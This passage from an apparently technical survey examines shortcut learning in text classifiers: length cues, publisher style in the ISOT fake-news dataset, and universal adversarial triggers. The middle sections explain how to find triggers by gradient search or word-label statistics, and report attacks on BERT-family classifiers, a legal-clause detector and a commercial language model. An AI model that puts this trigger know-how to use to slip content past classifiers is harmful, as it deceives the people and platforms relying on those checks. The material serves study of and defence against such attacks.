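The more successful of the two repairs deleted every training review whose length occurred in only one class. For Yelp at 50% overlap, this left the reviews between 90 and 230 tokens long. Retraining RoBERTa on these raised its accuracy on the whole test set from 74.6% to 97.8%. It must therefore have classified at least about 95% of the reverse-pattern reviews correctly, even if it made no errors on those with the original training pattern.

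The other repair added reviews with altered lengths to the training data. To lengthen short reviews, the researchers inserted about 15 blanks for every 100 tokens and had RoBERTa's pretrained language model fill them in. To shorten long reviews, they replaced pairs of neighbouring words with a single blank each, which the model also filled in.

| Dataset and initial overlap | No repair | Reviews deleted | Reviews lengthened and shortened |
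|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 80% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 90.4% |
| Amazon, 50% | 70.3% | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Amazon, 25% | 60.0% | 94.7% | 69.2% |
| Amazon, 0% | 53.2% | not possible | 62.8% |
| Yelp, 80% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Yelp, 50% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Yelp, 25% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% |
| Yelp, 0% | 56.0% | not possible | 69.0% |

Rewriting helped in six cases out of eight, though never nearly as much as deletion, and on Yelp at 80% overlap it lowered the score by almost eight points. It did increase the overlap in that case, from 80% to 89%, so something else must have gone wrong. The rewriting may have introduced a new unintended feature. It added words only to favourable reviews and removed them only from unfavourable ones, so any trace of either operation would also reveal the label. The drop could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

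Deletion is impossible when the classes share no lengths, and when data are scarce it removes examples the classifier needs. These collections had hundreds of thousands of reviews to spare, while Pal and Tople had 5,335 training articles. Deletion also equalises only the range of lengths, so one class can still be longer on average.

Changes to the training method are less dependable. In earlier work with Cossette and Lamontagne, Baillargeon had stopped recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs) from using length by penalising large weights. The same penalty did not stop the insurance classifier from using it.

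Large language models can learn a length cue from examples in the prompt, without retraining. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) prompted Llama 3 and four other models, with up to eight billion parameters, using the shortest labelled examples of one class and the longest of the other. The models then did worse on texts whose length did not match the examples of their class. The effect generally appeared with about eight or more examples, and on one dataset an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to cause it. In a separate test of one model family, larger models were not consistently more or less affected.

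Examples in a prompt can also undo the bias. When Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 on 200 examples selected by length, it learned to use length as a cue, but 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt largely cancelled this bias. Examples with the opposite length pattern gave the model the opposite bias. Their results are averages over four runs.

### Checking a dataset for a length cue

Anyone with a two-class dataset can adapt the review experiment to check a classifier:

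1. Count each text's tokens with the model's own tokeniser, stopping at the model's limit.
2. Sort the texts of each class into length bands and compute the overlap.
3. Find the length that best separates the classes, and divide the test set into texts that follow the pattern and texts that break it.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy on the two parts.
5. Retrain it with equal numbers from both classes in every length band, and repeat step 4.

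Suppose a test set has 500 fake and 500 real articles with these lengths:

| Length in tokens | Fake | Real | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 101 to 300 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Over 300 | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The length distributions of the two classes overlap by 70%, so a threshold of 100 tokens can give 65% accuracy from length alone. The 250 short fake articles and 400 longer real ones fit the pattern of fake articles being shorter, and the other 350 articles break it. If a classifier is right about 637 of the 650 articles that fit and 238 of the 350 that don't, its overall accuracy is 87.5%, but its accuracy is 98% on the first group and 68% on the second. With 350 articles, the margin of error on the lower figure is about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap. RoBERTa's gap was only about one point when it had trained on all the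 Amazon or Yelp reviews.

The final step, retraining on matched lengths, is necessary because the articles that break the pattern may be harder to classify for another reason. Perhaps most of the short real ones come from a single publisher with an unusual style. If the gap closes after retraining, the length imbalance in the training data caused it; otherwise, the developer should look for another cause.

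### Fake news that runs longer in Urdu

*When Benchmarks Mislead*, published in July 2026, examines Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 Urdu news items in which the fake articles are longer than the real ones, 117 words against 35. The difference was unintended. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out items from this collection. When the same classifier was applied to Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection with 6,711 fake and 6,677 real articles, it labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) fake. Notri-Fact's fake and real articles are about equally long, and much longer than most items in Ax-to-Grind, so the study concludes that the classifier had learned to treat long texts as fake.

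Ali, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already seen the same behaviour in *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*. They trained XLM-RoBERTa on Ax-to-Grind and on paraphrases of its items by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. When they tested it on two collections of longer articles, it labelled almost everything fake. In one of these collections, the true articles were longer, averaging 198 tokens against 134 for the fake ones, excluding very common words. Ali and colleagues also suspected that length was the cause. They had trained classifiers on short collections and tested them on long ones, and the reverse, so the claim in *When Benchmarks Mislead* to be the first study to do this for Urdu is mistaken.

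Length is a plausible cause, but the two classes in Ax-to-Grind also differ in other ways. Harris, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Ax-to-Grind Urdu* that the real items came from the websites of established newspapers and news channels. The fake ones came from other websites and from crowdsourcing, and include captions of fake videos and pictures shared on social media. The fake items use almost twice as many different words as the real ones, 25,176 against 12,894, though longer texts would have a larger vocabulary anyway. A classifier could have learned to recognise the sources instead of the length.

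The classifier could also have learned to recognise headlines. Ali and colleagues describe the items in Ax-to-Grind as headlines, whereas each text in Notri-Fact joins a headline to the body of its article. If the classifier associated headline style with "real", it would reject full articles for lacking it, whatever their length. The collections in Ali and colleagues' test also consisted of full articles, so their result does not rule this out.

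The averages also exaggerate the typical difference in length. Half of the items in Ax-to-Grind have at most 39 tokens, while the longest 5% have at least 545. If nearly all of those longest items are fake, they alone account for more than a third of the average length of fake items.

### What a 50-word limit can show

*When Benchmarks Mislead* tried to measure the influence of length by cutting every Ax-to-Grind item to its first 50 words, then training and testing a new classifier on the shortened items. Its F1 was 0.922, compared with 0.929 for the full texts. The study infers that the full-text classifier used length, but that this added little to its score.

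This result fits the opposite conclusion just as well. If a new classifier does almost as well without the length difference, the original may never have needed it. The 50-word limit also doesn't fully remove the difference. Every item longer than 50 words now has exactly 50, and because the fake items were longer on average, the new classifier could have learned that a text that reaches the limit is still more likely to be fake.

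Running the new classifier on Notri-Fact articles cut to 50 words would have been a useful test. If it still labelled nearly all of them fake, length could hardly be the main cause. A simpler test, which needs no retraining, would be to cut the articles to about 35 words and run the original classifier on them. If it then labelled many of them real, the cause would be either length or something in the deleted text. Adding filler to restore the original length would help distinguish the two.

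The reason transfer succeeded in the other direction is also unclear. XLM-RoBERTa trained on Notri-Fact reached an F1 of 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind. The study's explanation is that Notri-Fact's equal lengths forced the model to use content. That fits the review experiment, where matching the lengths restored accuracy. But the two collections also differ in topics, sources and type of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

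### Scores that cannot be right

The study's main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 for fake articles and the F1 for real ones. It gives a macro F1 of 0.005 for the transfer from Ax-to-Grind to Notri-Fact, which is impossible for a classifier that labels nearly everything fake in a balanced collection. Suppose that 17 of its 38 "real" verdicts were correct. Its 13,350 "fake" verdicts then include 6,690 of the 6,711 fake articles, and the scores are

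F1 for fake = 2 × 6,690 / (13,350 + 6,711) = 0.667

F1 for real = 2 × 17 / (38 + 6,677) = 0.005

macro F1 = (0.667 + 0.005) / 2 = 0.336

So the published 0.005 is probably the F1 for real articles alone. This mistake doesn't affect the finding that 99.7% of the verdicts were "fake". But the study also argues that only a single crude rule could produce a score of 0.005, since an ordinary failure to generalise would give about 0.50. The correct comparison is between 0.50 and 0.34, which is a much smaller gap.

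Similar errors affect the study's English results. The study trained XLM-RoBERTa separately on WELFake and ISOT and tested each classifier on the other collection. It reports macro F1 scores of 0.006 for training on WELFake and testing on ISOT, and 0.251 for the reverse, both with an accuracy of about 50%. Neither score is possible, because 50% accuracy with two classes implies a macro F1 of at least one third.

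If the accuracies are right, both transfers failed, but length probably doesn't explain why. Fake articles in WELFake average 893 words and real ones 679, and the study counts this difference as a contributing cause. However, its classifiers read only the first 256 tokens of each article, while the average article had 1,127 tokens in WELFake and 558 in ISOT. Most of the difference in length was therefore in text the classifiers never processed. The study also suggests that classifiers trained on ISOT recognise the publisher. This explanation is more convincing, since *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that the news agency's name appears in 99.21% of the real articles in ISOT.

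The failure from WELFake to ISOT is also puzzling because WELFake probably contains much of ISOT, so a classifier trained on WELFake should have done very well on ISOT. The description of the *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* lists four older datasets that it merges, one of them called Reuters. *Dac-Fake* (2025) describes a dataset of nearly that name with 44,898 articles, the same size as ISOT and with the same sources. *When Benchmarks Mislead* reports that it found no text in both collections, but it looked only for exact matches and would have missed copies with small differences in formatting. The 50% accuracy may therefore point to an error in the experiment rather than a shortcut.

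The sarcasm results add little. A classifier trained on debate forum posts had an F1 of 0.642 on tweets, down from 0.788 on forum posts. The study gives conflicting accounts of the reverse experiment, which involved training on tweets and testing on forum posts. Its results section reports that several attempts all ended with a macro F1 of about 0.004, but its discussion of limitations states that a technical error prevented the experiment from being completed. Length could not have been a shortcut in that experiment anyway, because ironic and non-ironic tweets both averaged about 14 words. The study also describes the forum posts as balanced in length, although the non-sarcastic ones were 34% longer, a slightly larger imbalance than the one it identifies as the problem in WELFake.

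### Which way to change the length

Longer texts tend to be fake in Ax-to-Grind, the Urdu collection, and real in Pal and Tople's articles. A writer who wanted to get a false story past the classifier trained on Ax-to-Grind would therefore shorten it, and someone who wanted a true report flagged would lengthen it. The direction can differ even between related English datasets. WELFake includes a dataset by McIntire, who compiled Pal and Tople's articles, but WELFake's fake articles are longer on average than its real ones.

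Nobody in these studies tried either edit, so their results concern distribution shift, not steering. With the classifiers trained on long complaints and short praise, a customer could probably get a complaint classified as praise by keeping it under 127 tokens. The outcome is harder to predict for the Urdu classifier, because a shortened article would still read like the start of an article, and the classifier may respond to that.

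## Words and short phrases that change the verdict on almost any input

A trigger is a fixed word or phrase that pushes almost any input towards one class. An attacker who has found one can paste it into any number of texts or pass it on to others. Word swaps, by contrast, have to be worked out afresh for each text, and changing an article's length means adding or deleting whole sentences. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, presented a method for finding triggers and used the results to work out what the attacked classifiers had learned.

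### Searching for a trigger

The search assumes the white-box setting. The attacker picks a target class, takes a batch of texts from another class and puts a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of each. They then compute the classifier's average loss for the target class over the batch. A lower loss means the classifier is closer to predicting the target class for these texts.

The next step is to find better words. The gradient g describes how the loss changes as each number in a trigger word's vector changes. If the present word has vector e and a candidate has vector e′, the swap changes the loss by roughly

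(e′ − e)·g

Suppose "the" has the vector (0.1, 0.1) and the gradient is (−2, 1). Replacing "the" with "boat", at (0.5, 0.4), should change the loss by 0.4 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.5. For "lamp", at (0.7, −0.2), the estimate is −1.5, so "lamp" is the better candidate. This calculation is fast enough to run over the whole vocabulary. Because it is an approximation, the attacker tries the most promising candidates on the actual texts, keeps the best, and repeats with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

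Wallace and colleagues first attacked an LSTM that classified sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They barred a list of sentiment words from the added phrases, or triggers, because putting "amazing" in front of a hostile review might change its meaning. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of favourable sentences cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to unfavourable ones cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on favourable sentences at 46% for one added word and 13% for ten.

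### One word in front of a sentence

A single word caused far more errors in natural language inference. Wallace and colleagues used SNLI, a Stanford collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs labelled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The table shows how well one network built on GloVe classified entailment pairs with a word added before the second sentence.

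| Added word | How they chose it | Accuracy on entailment pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.46% |
| nobody | Gradient search | 0.15% |
| championship | Gradient search | 0.06% |
| sad | Gradient search | 0.50% |
| no | Correlation with "contradiction" | 2.26% |
| tv | Correlation with "contradiction" | 1.45% |
| naked | Correlation with "contradiction" | 3.77% |

The last three words came from ranking SNLI's vocabulary by how strongly each word is associated with the label "contradiction". This ranking requires only the dataset and no access to a model, yet the resulting triggers were almost as strong as those found by search.

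These correlations are dataset artefacts, meaning patterns that come from how people built the dataset. SNLI's contributors read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was true of it, one that might be true and one that was false. An easy way to write a false sentence is to claim that nobody is there, or that everyone is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues had shown in 2018 that words in these sentences often predict the label, and several of the same words turned up in the search. With "nobody" in front, the network labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs contradictions. The triggers also worked on a model that was not used in the search. Adding "nobody" cut that model's accuracy on the same pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%.

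But some of these words can change the correct answer. "People are outside" may follow from a caption, but "no people are outside" contradicts it, and "sad people are outside" adds a claim the caption doesn't support. The network labelled 94% of the pairs with "sad" as neutral, which would be right in such cases. If the sentence starts with "a" or "the", the added word usually makes it ungrammatical. "Tv" and "championship" are better evidence, because they seldom combine with the rest of the sentence to make a new claim.

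### Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

Wallace and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(word, class) = log( p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) )

For a collection of reviews, p(word, class) can be the share of all reviews that contain the word and belong to the class. The denominator is what that share would be if the word and the class were unrelated, in which case the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be zero.

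Take 1,000 reviews, half of them unfavourable, and suppose that "matinee" occurs in 40 reviews, 36 of them unfavourable. Then

PMI = log( 0.036 / (0.04 × 0.5) ) = log 1.8 = 0.59

PMI takes no account of how common a word is. If "turnip" occurs in just two reviews, both unfavourable, its PMI is log 2, or 0.69. That is the highest possible value here, although two reviews are hardly evidence of anything. Local mutual information, or LMI, corrects for this by multiplying PMI by the joint frequency:

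LMI(word, class) = p(word, class) × PMI(word, class)

"Matinee" then scores 0.036 × 0.59 = 0.021 and "turnip" scores 0.002 × 0.69 = 0.0014, so the more common word ranks much higher. A news agency's name that appears in nearly every real article in a dataset would score high on both measures. Wallace and colleagues kept PMI but added 100 to every count, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

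All ten of the triggers they list for "contradiction" ranked in the top 3% of SNLI's vocabulary by PMI with that label. For "entailment", only five of ten ranked in the top 5%, and the triggers largely failed to push pairs into that class. They suspect that models recognise entailment mainly by the words the two sentences share. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap because it doesn't change with the first sentence. Triggers can exploit an association between a word and a label, but many shortcuts, such as relying on word overlap, take a different form.

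### Unfair clauses in terms of service

An attacker who has only the training data can use these rankings. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, tried this on a program that warns consumers about unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. A company whose terms contain such clauses has a reason to want them labelled fair.

The dataset had 20,417 clauses from 100 contracts, and legal experts had judged about a tenth of them unfair. The classifier was a fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text. The researchers inserted triggers into the unfair clauses of contracts it had not seen:

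| Inserted text | What the attacker needs | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 80.1% |
| Eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" | Training data | about 76% |
| Eight words with the highest LMI for "fair" | Training data | about 60% |
| Three searched tokens | The model | 57% to 63% |
| Eight searched tokens | The model | 13% to 23% |

The paper also gives 80.1% as the classifier's F1 on unfair clauses, so the figures labeled accuracy may be F1 scores. Either way, eight words chosen by counting lowered the score about as much as three words chosen with full access to the model.

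PMI probably did badly because the classes were imbalanced. With 89.5% of the training clauses fair, the highest PMI a word can have with "fair" is log(1/0.895), or 0.11, and any word that never occurs in an unfair clause reaches it. The top of the PMI list was therefore full of incidental words such as "Berlin" and "Android", which the classifier had learned little about. The LMI list had common words such as "information", "payment" and "please".

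To test whether people would notice the triggers, the researchers showed 19 participants sets of four sentences from contracts and asked which one had been altered. Some of the triggers found by search were unrestricted and could include word fragments and BERT's special marker tokens, while the rest were restricted mostly to whole words. On average, participants identified the unrestricted triggers 21% more accurately and 19% faster than the restricted ones, and they found each trigger with a visible fragment or marker more than 90% of the time. The LMI words were between the two kinds in how easily participants noticed them.

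The LMI words were harder to notice than the strongest searched triggers. The whole-word searched triggers were even harder to notice, and at eight tokens they cut accuracy to between 14% and 23%. The LMI words still have an advantage for an attacker because they require no access to the model. The comparison of how noticeable the triggers were is rough because it included only one LMI trigger and the participants were acquaintances of the researchers.

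### Triggers that read like English

Someone skimming a review would probably notice a nonsense trigger such as "zoning tapping fiennes". In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for more natural triggers using a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. Their search adjusts those numbers to raise the classifier's loss, but keeps them close to their starting values so that the phrase stays readable. The researchers ran the search from 256 starting points and chose a phrase that scored well on both fluency and damage to the classifier.

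Eight-word phrases cut an LSTM's accuracy from 89.0% to 27.0% on favourable film-review sentences and from 82.6% to 8.6% on unfavourable ones. The older search lowered these figures further, to 15.5% and 2.9%. Even the three words "combined energy efficiency" cut accuracy on unfavourable sentences to 20.0%. The search accounts for part of the drop, since the best of 256 random phrases from the same generator reduced accuracy only to 43.2% and 39.7%.

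The results on SNLI are less convincing. Putting "he was jailed" in front of the second sentence lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%. But a caption about people in a park doesn't imply that anyone was jailed, so the classifier may have been right to stop labeling these pairs as entailments. Random phrases from the generator lowered accuracy on these pairs just as much. A fluent trigger is harder to notice because it means something, but in a task like SNLI that meaning can also change the correct label.

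People shown single texts judged 44% of those with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of those with the older kind and 83% of unaltered texts. The new triggers also worked on classifiers other than the one used in the search. Those found on the LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points on favourable sentences and 51 on unfavourable ones. Triggers also transferred between two LSTMs trained on different collections of film reviews, lowering accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

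### Spreading the triggers over the classes

If a trigger works because it occurs mostly with one label, a developer can add training examples that pair it equally often with every label. In those examples, its PMI with each label is zero, so it no longer helps predict the label. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, tried this on a small version of Electra. They found one-word triggers by searching on another model, then fine-tuned Electra further on 6,000 SNLI pairs, half of which had a trigger before the second sentence.

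| Stage and added word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair, none | 90.2% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Before repair, searched trigger | 25.8% | 25.8% | 83.6% |
| Before repair, random word | 71.2% | 84.0% | 91.6% |
| After repair, none | 88.9% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| After repair, searched trigger | 90.1% | 87.5% | 92.0% |

The repair restored accuracy under the known triggers and lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by at most two points. However, Verma and Agarwal did not search for new triggers against the repaired model, and such a search might find other words associated with a label in SNLI. They also did not test the repaired model with random words, which had lowered accuracy on entailment pairs by 19 points before the repair.

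The added training pairs may also have replaced one shortcut with another. In the tests, each class had its own triggers, with "nobody" in front of entailment pairs and "cats" in front of neutral ones. If the added pairs followed the same scheme, the model would have learned to treat "nobody" as a sign of entailment. The paper describes the triggers as uniformly distributed, which suggests the pairs did not follow it. But the repaired model did slightly better with triggers than without them in all three classes, as one would expect if the triggers now indicated the correct class. The differences are small enough to be chance. Testing the repaired model on contradiction pairs with "nobody" in front would show whether it had learned the new shortcut.

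Retraining does not always work this well. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) generated natural-sounding triggers for film reviews and added them to the training data, but accuracy under attack rose only from 12% to 48%.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different repair, for fine-tuned language models. In its training data for Llama 3, reviews that mentioned ambiance tended to have higher sentiment scores. During training, the model was instructed to score such reviews higher. It then did much better on test reviews with the opposite pattern than a model trained without the instruction. As with balanced triggers, the developer has to know the cue in advance, since instructions that named a different concept worked much worse.

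### Triggers from the teacher alone

Attackers can also find triggers using the teacher's training data. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched for phrases that made the public RoBERTa model worse at guessing missing words in Wikipedia text, without using a student or any task data. They then tested the phrases on students for six tasks, including detecting fake news and fake reviews.

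The outcome depended on how the developer had built the student. Some students kept RoBERTa's original word-guessing format, so that a film review became "It was a ___ movie" followed by the text, and the word that filled the gap determined the class. The researchers trained these on only 16 to 64 examples per class. The others had a new classification layer, like most students described so far. An attack counted as a success if any of three triggers changed a correct verdict:

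| Student | Searched on the teacher | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the word-guessing format | 49.9% | 17.7% |
| New classification layer | 9.3% | 7.0% |

For fake news, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against the first kind of student and 3% of the time against the second, where it did almost the same as random words. A shared teacher therefore gave the attacker a large advantage only when the student still used the teacher much as its makers had trained it. More training examples also weakened the attack.

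Many of the triggers looked like leftover text from web pages, such as the labels on buttons for sharing a page or replaying a video. The researchers infer that RoBERTa had learned odd associations from badly cleaned pages in its training data. Such words stand out in ordinary prose, so one possible defence is to delete any word whose removal makes the text more predictable to a language model. On film reviews, this filter cut the success rate of one set of triggers from 63% to 14%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. It would probably be less effective against fluent triggers.

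### Classifiers built on current language models

Recent language models still respond to text unrelated to the question. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that irrelevant prompts steered models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters towards a range of behaviours. A writer who controls only the article can't use this directly, because the developer writes the prompt.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial language model that answers a developer's question about a text by giving a probability for each permitted answer. They changed only the text. For each of nine datasets, they used ten documents to find one short phrase, then added it to other documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently. The phrases could not contain words related to the question's subject, so the correct answer stayed the same. They changed the verdict on 114 of 264 documents (43%),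 with rates from 10% to 67% across datasets, while a neutral note changed none. The total excludes film reviews, because added text can change a review's sentiment.

These phrases seem to work differently from "nobody" in SNLI. When Liu and colleagues changed the phrases' wording or order, the altered phrases changed at most 4% of the verdicts, so the effect does not come from single words tied to a label. Developers don't train Jev separately for each task. They only write a new question, so different tasks share the entire model, whereas students share only a teacher. On average, a phrase found on one dataset changed 18% of the verdicts on another with a different question. One phrase changed between 90% and 100% of the verdicts on five other datasets that the researchers had not used in the search.

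## Publisher style in a widely used fake-news dataset

A developer who knows about a trigger can delete it or spread it evenly over the classes. That helps much less when each class comes from different publishers, because the texts then differ in thousands of small habits of wording. ISOT, which also circulates as the "Fake and Real News" dataset, has this problem. Studies that train classifiers on it routinely report scores above 0.98. In September 2026 Yuvraj Verma, an independent researcher, examined what those scores measure in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*

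### One news agency and many flagged websites

The Information Security and Object Technology (ISOT) lab at the University of Victoria in Canada compiled the dataset, which is named after the lab. It has 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones. According to *When Benchmarks Mislead*, the fake articles come from websites that Wikipedia and the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged. Virtually all the real ones come from the news agency Reuters, so the labels correspond to the publisher. The lab, however, describes the real articles as coming from "different legitimate news sites".

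Verma found three obvious giveaways. One is a subject field attached to each article. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while fake ones have one of six others, such as "left-news" or "US_News". A classifier given only this field, without the text, reached an F1 of 1.000. This giveaway affects only studies that include the field in the classifier's input.

Another giveaway is the tag "(Reuters)", which appears in nearly every real article but in only 0.04% of the fake ones. The last is the dataset's 6,251 duplicates, nearly all of which are fake articles. If a developer splits the dataset at random without removing them, 19.37% of the test documents also appear word for word in the training data, so a classifier can classify them correctly by memorizing that data.

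To measure the effect of each giveaway, Verma used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Its features were tf-idf scores for single words and pairs of adjacent words.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Title and text, uncleaned | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, agency's name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, both removed | 0.9814 |

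### Why removing the giveaways is not enough

An F1 of 0.9814 is still far too high for a program that cannot check facts, so Verma looked for the remaining signal. Training on only 543 articles, 2% of the training set, gave an F1 of 0.933. Headlines alone gave 0.927. When Verma deleted the 100 words with the largest weights and retrained the classifier, its F1 was 0.960. Deleting the top 1,000 gave 0.926.

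The strongest words include "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "video", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from how websites present and credit pictures. Without these words, a classifier can easily use many weaker ones instead. Suppose an article contains 100 words that are each 5% more common in Reuters reports than on the flagged websites, and that they occur independently. Together they multiply the odds that the article came from Reuters by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. If 20 of them are deleted, the rest still multiply the odds by about 50.

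Some of this signal comes from subject matter rather than style. The 20 strongest words also include "gop", "hillary" and "minister", and almost half of the real articles are world news. Quick learning also does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut, since a few hundred examples may be enough to separate sport from politics. But a few hundred examples should not be enough to teach a program which news reports are true.

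### Why the data cannot separate style from truth

Verma argues that the problem lies in the data, so a better model trained on the same articles would not solve it. Write each article as a pair (s, c), where s is the publisher's style and c is the content that bears on its truth. Now compare a rule that looks only at s with one that looks only at c:

| Article | Style rule | Truth rule | In the dataset, on this account |
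|---|---|---|---|
| True, agency style | real | real | yes |
| False, flagged site's style | fake | fake | yes |
| False, agency style | real | fake | no |
| True, flagged site's style | fake | real | no |

The style rule and the truth rule disagree only about articles that the dataset lacks, so no loss computed from the data can separate them. Training therefore produces the style rule, which is easier to learn. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because two explanations fit the data equally well. Solving it requires both true and false articles from the same publisher.

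The situation is probably worse than the table suggests, because unreliable websites also publish true stories. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from NELA, a large collection that labels articles by publisher. A Daily Mail report about a politician suing a comedian was accurate and closely resembled reports on sites with high reliability ratings, but it was labelled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail published it. If ISOT contains articles like this, training favours the style rule, because it matches their labels and the truth rule does not.

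*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) used a collection that avoids this problem. BuzzFeed journalists had individually checked its 1,627 articles, which came from nine publishers. Six of the publishers were strongly partisan, three on the left and three on the right. Of the partisan articles that made factual claims, 61% were mostly true, but labelling by publisher would have marked them all as fake.

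A classifier based on features of style separated partisan from mainstream articles with 75% accuracy. The researchers tested it on publishers absent from its training data, so it could not rely on recognising individual publishers. Style was almost useless for identifying false articles among the partisan publishers. The best F1 for false articles was 0.46, while calling every article false would have scored 0.56. The collection is small, however, with 291 partisan articles that count as false, and most of those mix true and false claims.

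### A test on new topics

Verma next tested the best of four linear classifiers on topics absent from its training data. The training articles were Reuters reports on politics and fake articles with the subjects "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test articles were Reuters world news and fake articles with the three remaining subjects. The classifier's F1 was 0.9905 on an ordinary random split and 0.8067 on the new topics.

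Part of the drop comes from the change in class balance. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the new one, which had about 1,312 fake articles and 9,712 real ones. The classifier flagged 95% of the fake articles, or about 1,246, but also about 531 real ones, so its precision was 1,246 / 1,777, or 0.70.

To correct for this, Verma repeatedly drew a random sample of real articles large enough to restore the original balance, which takes about 1,534. At the same error rate, the classifier flags 84 of them, so its precision rises to 0.94 and its F1 to about 0.943, in line with the published average of 0.9427.

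The correction makes the comparison fair, and the lower figure is still correct. The classifier flagged 5.5% of real articles, up from 0.6%. On a platform with few fake articles, most of the harm would come from such false alarms.

Verma also reports average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks articles and doesn't depend on where it draws the line between the classes. Sort the articles from the highest fake score to the lowest. For each fake article, compute the precision of the list down to that point, then take the average:

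average precision = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

If the order is fake, real, fake, real, the two precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of articles that are fake.

Average precision depends on class balance, though Verma treats it as unaffected. Replacing each real article in the example with three identical ones lowers the second precision to 2/5 and the average to 0.70, although the classifier is no worse at telling the classes apart. ROC-AUC, the probability that a random fake article gets a higher fake score than a random real one, does not depend on class balance. It is 0.75 in both versions of the example, and 0.5 for guessing.

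| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| F1, balance matched | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The fall in ROC-AUC confirms that both models ranked the new articles less well. Average precision fell by 5.2 percentage points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT, but these figures overstate how much the ranking worsened.

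### Why DistilBERT did worse

DistilBERT, which Verma had fine-tuned on the same articles, was the better model on the random split but failed on the new topics. It caught nearly every fake article but also labelled about 77% of the genuine world news as fake. Although it still scored most fake articles higher than most real ones (ROC-AUC 0.9654), the real articles' scores had shifted across the decision boundary. The best boundary would have given an F1 of 0.80, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics.

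Developers usually choose between versions of a model by comparing scores on a validation set, which is data held out of training. Here the validation articles came from the training topics, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was 0.9995. A developer looking only at that score would have had no reason to expect the same model to score 0.259 on world news.

Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which change the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the training examples. F1 on the new topics was consistently low, averaging 0.258 with a standard deviation of 0.024. With the balance matched, it averaged 0.686 with a standard deviation of 0.025. Average precision varied more, averaging 0.861 with a standard deviation of 0.057, but even the best run, at 0.923, scored below the linear model.

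Verma concludes that the larger model used its extra capacity to learn the publisher's style more precisely, so its performance fell further when that style stopped predicting the label. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the real test articles still came from Reuters. A classifier that relied on general Reuters style should have recognised them as real. DistilBERT must have relied at least partly on something narrower, such as the subject matter of American political reporting or the conventions of those reports.

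Another weakness of the comparison is that DistilBERT received punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed for the linear model. Punctuation can contain shortcuts that fail on new topics, so the fuller text could have hurt DistilBERT, although Verma argues that it could only help. Running both models on identical text would separate the effect of model capacity from the effect of the input.

DistilBERT made few errors when the articles were split by date instead of topic. Its F1 on the later articles was 0.992, presumably because the publishers wrote in much the same way throughout the period.

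### Transfer to other collections

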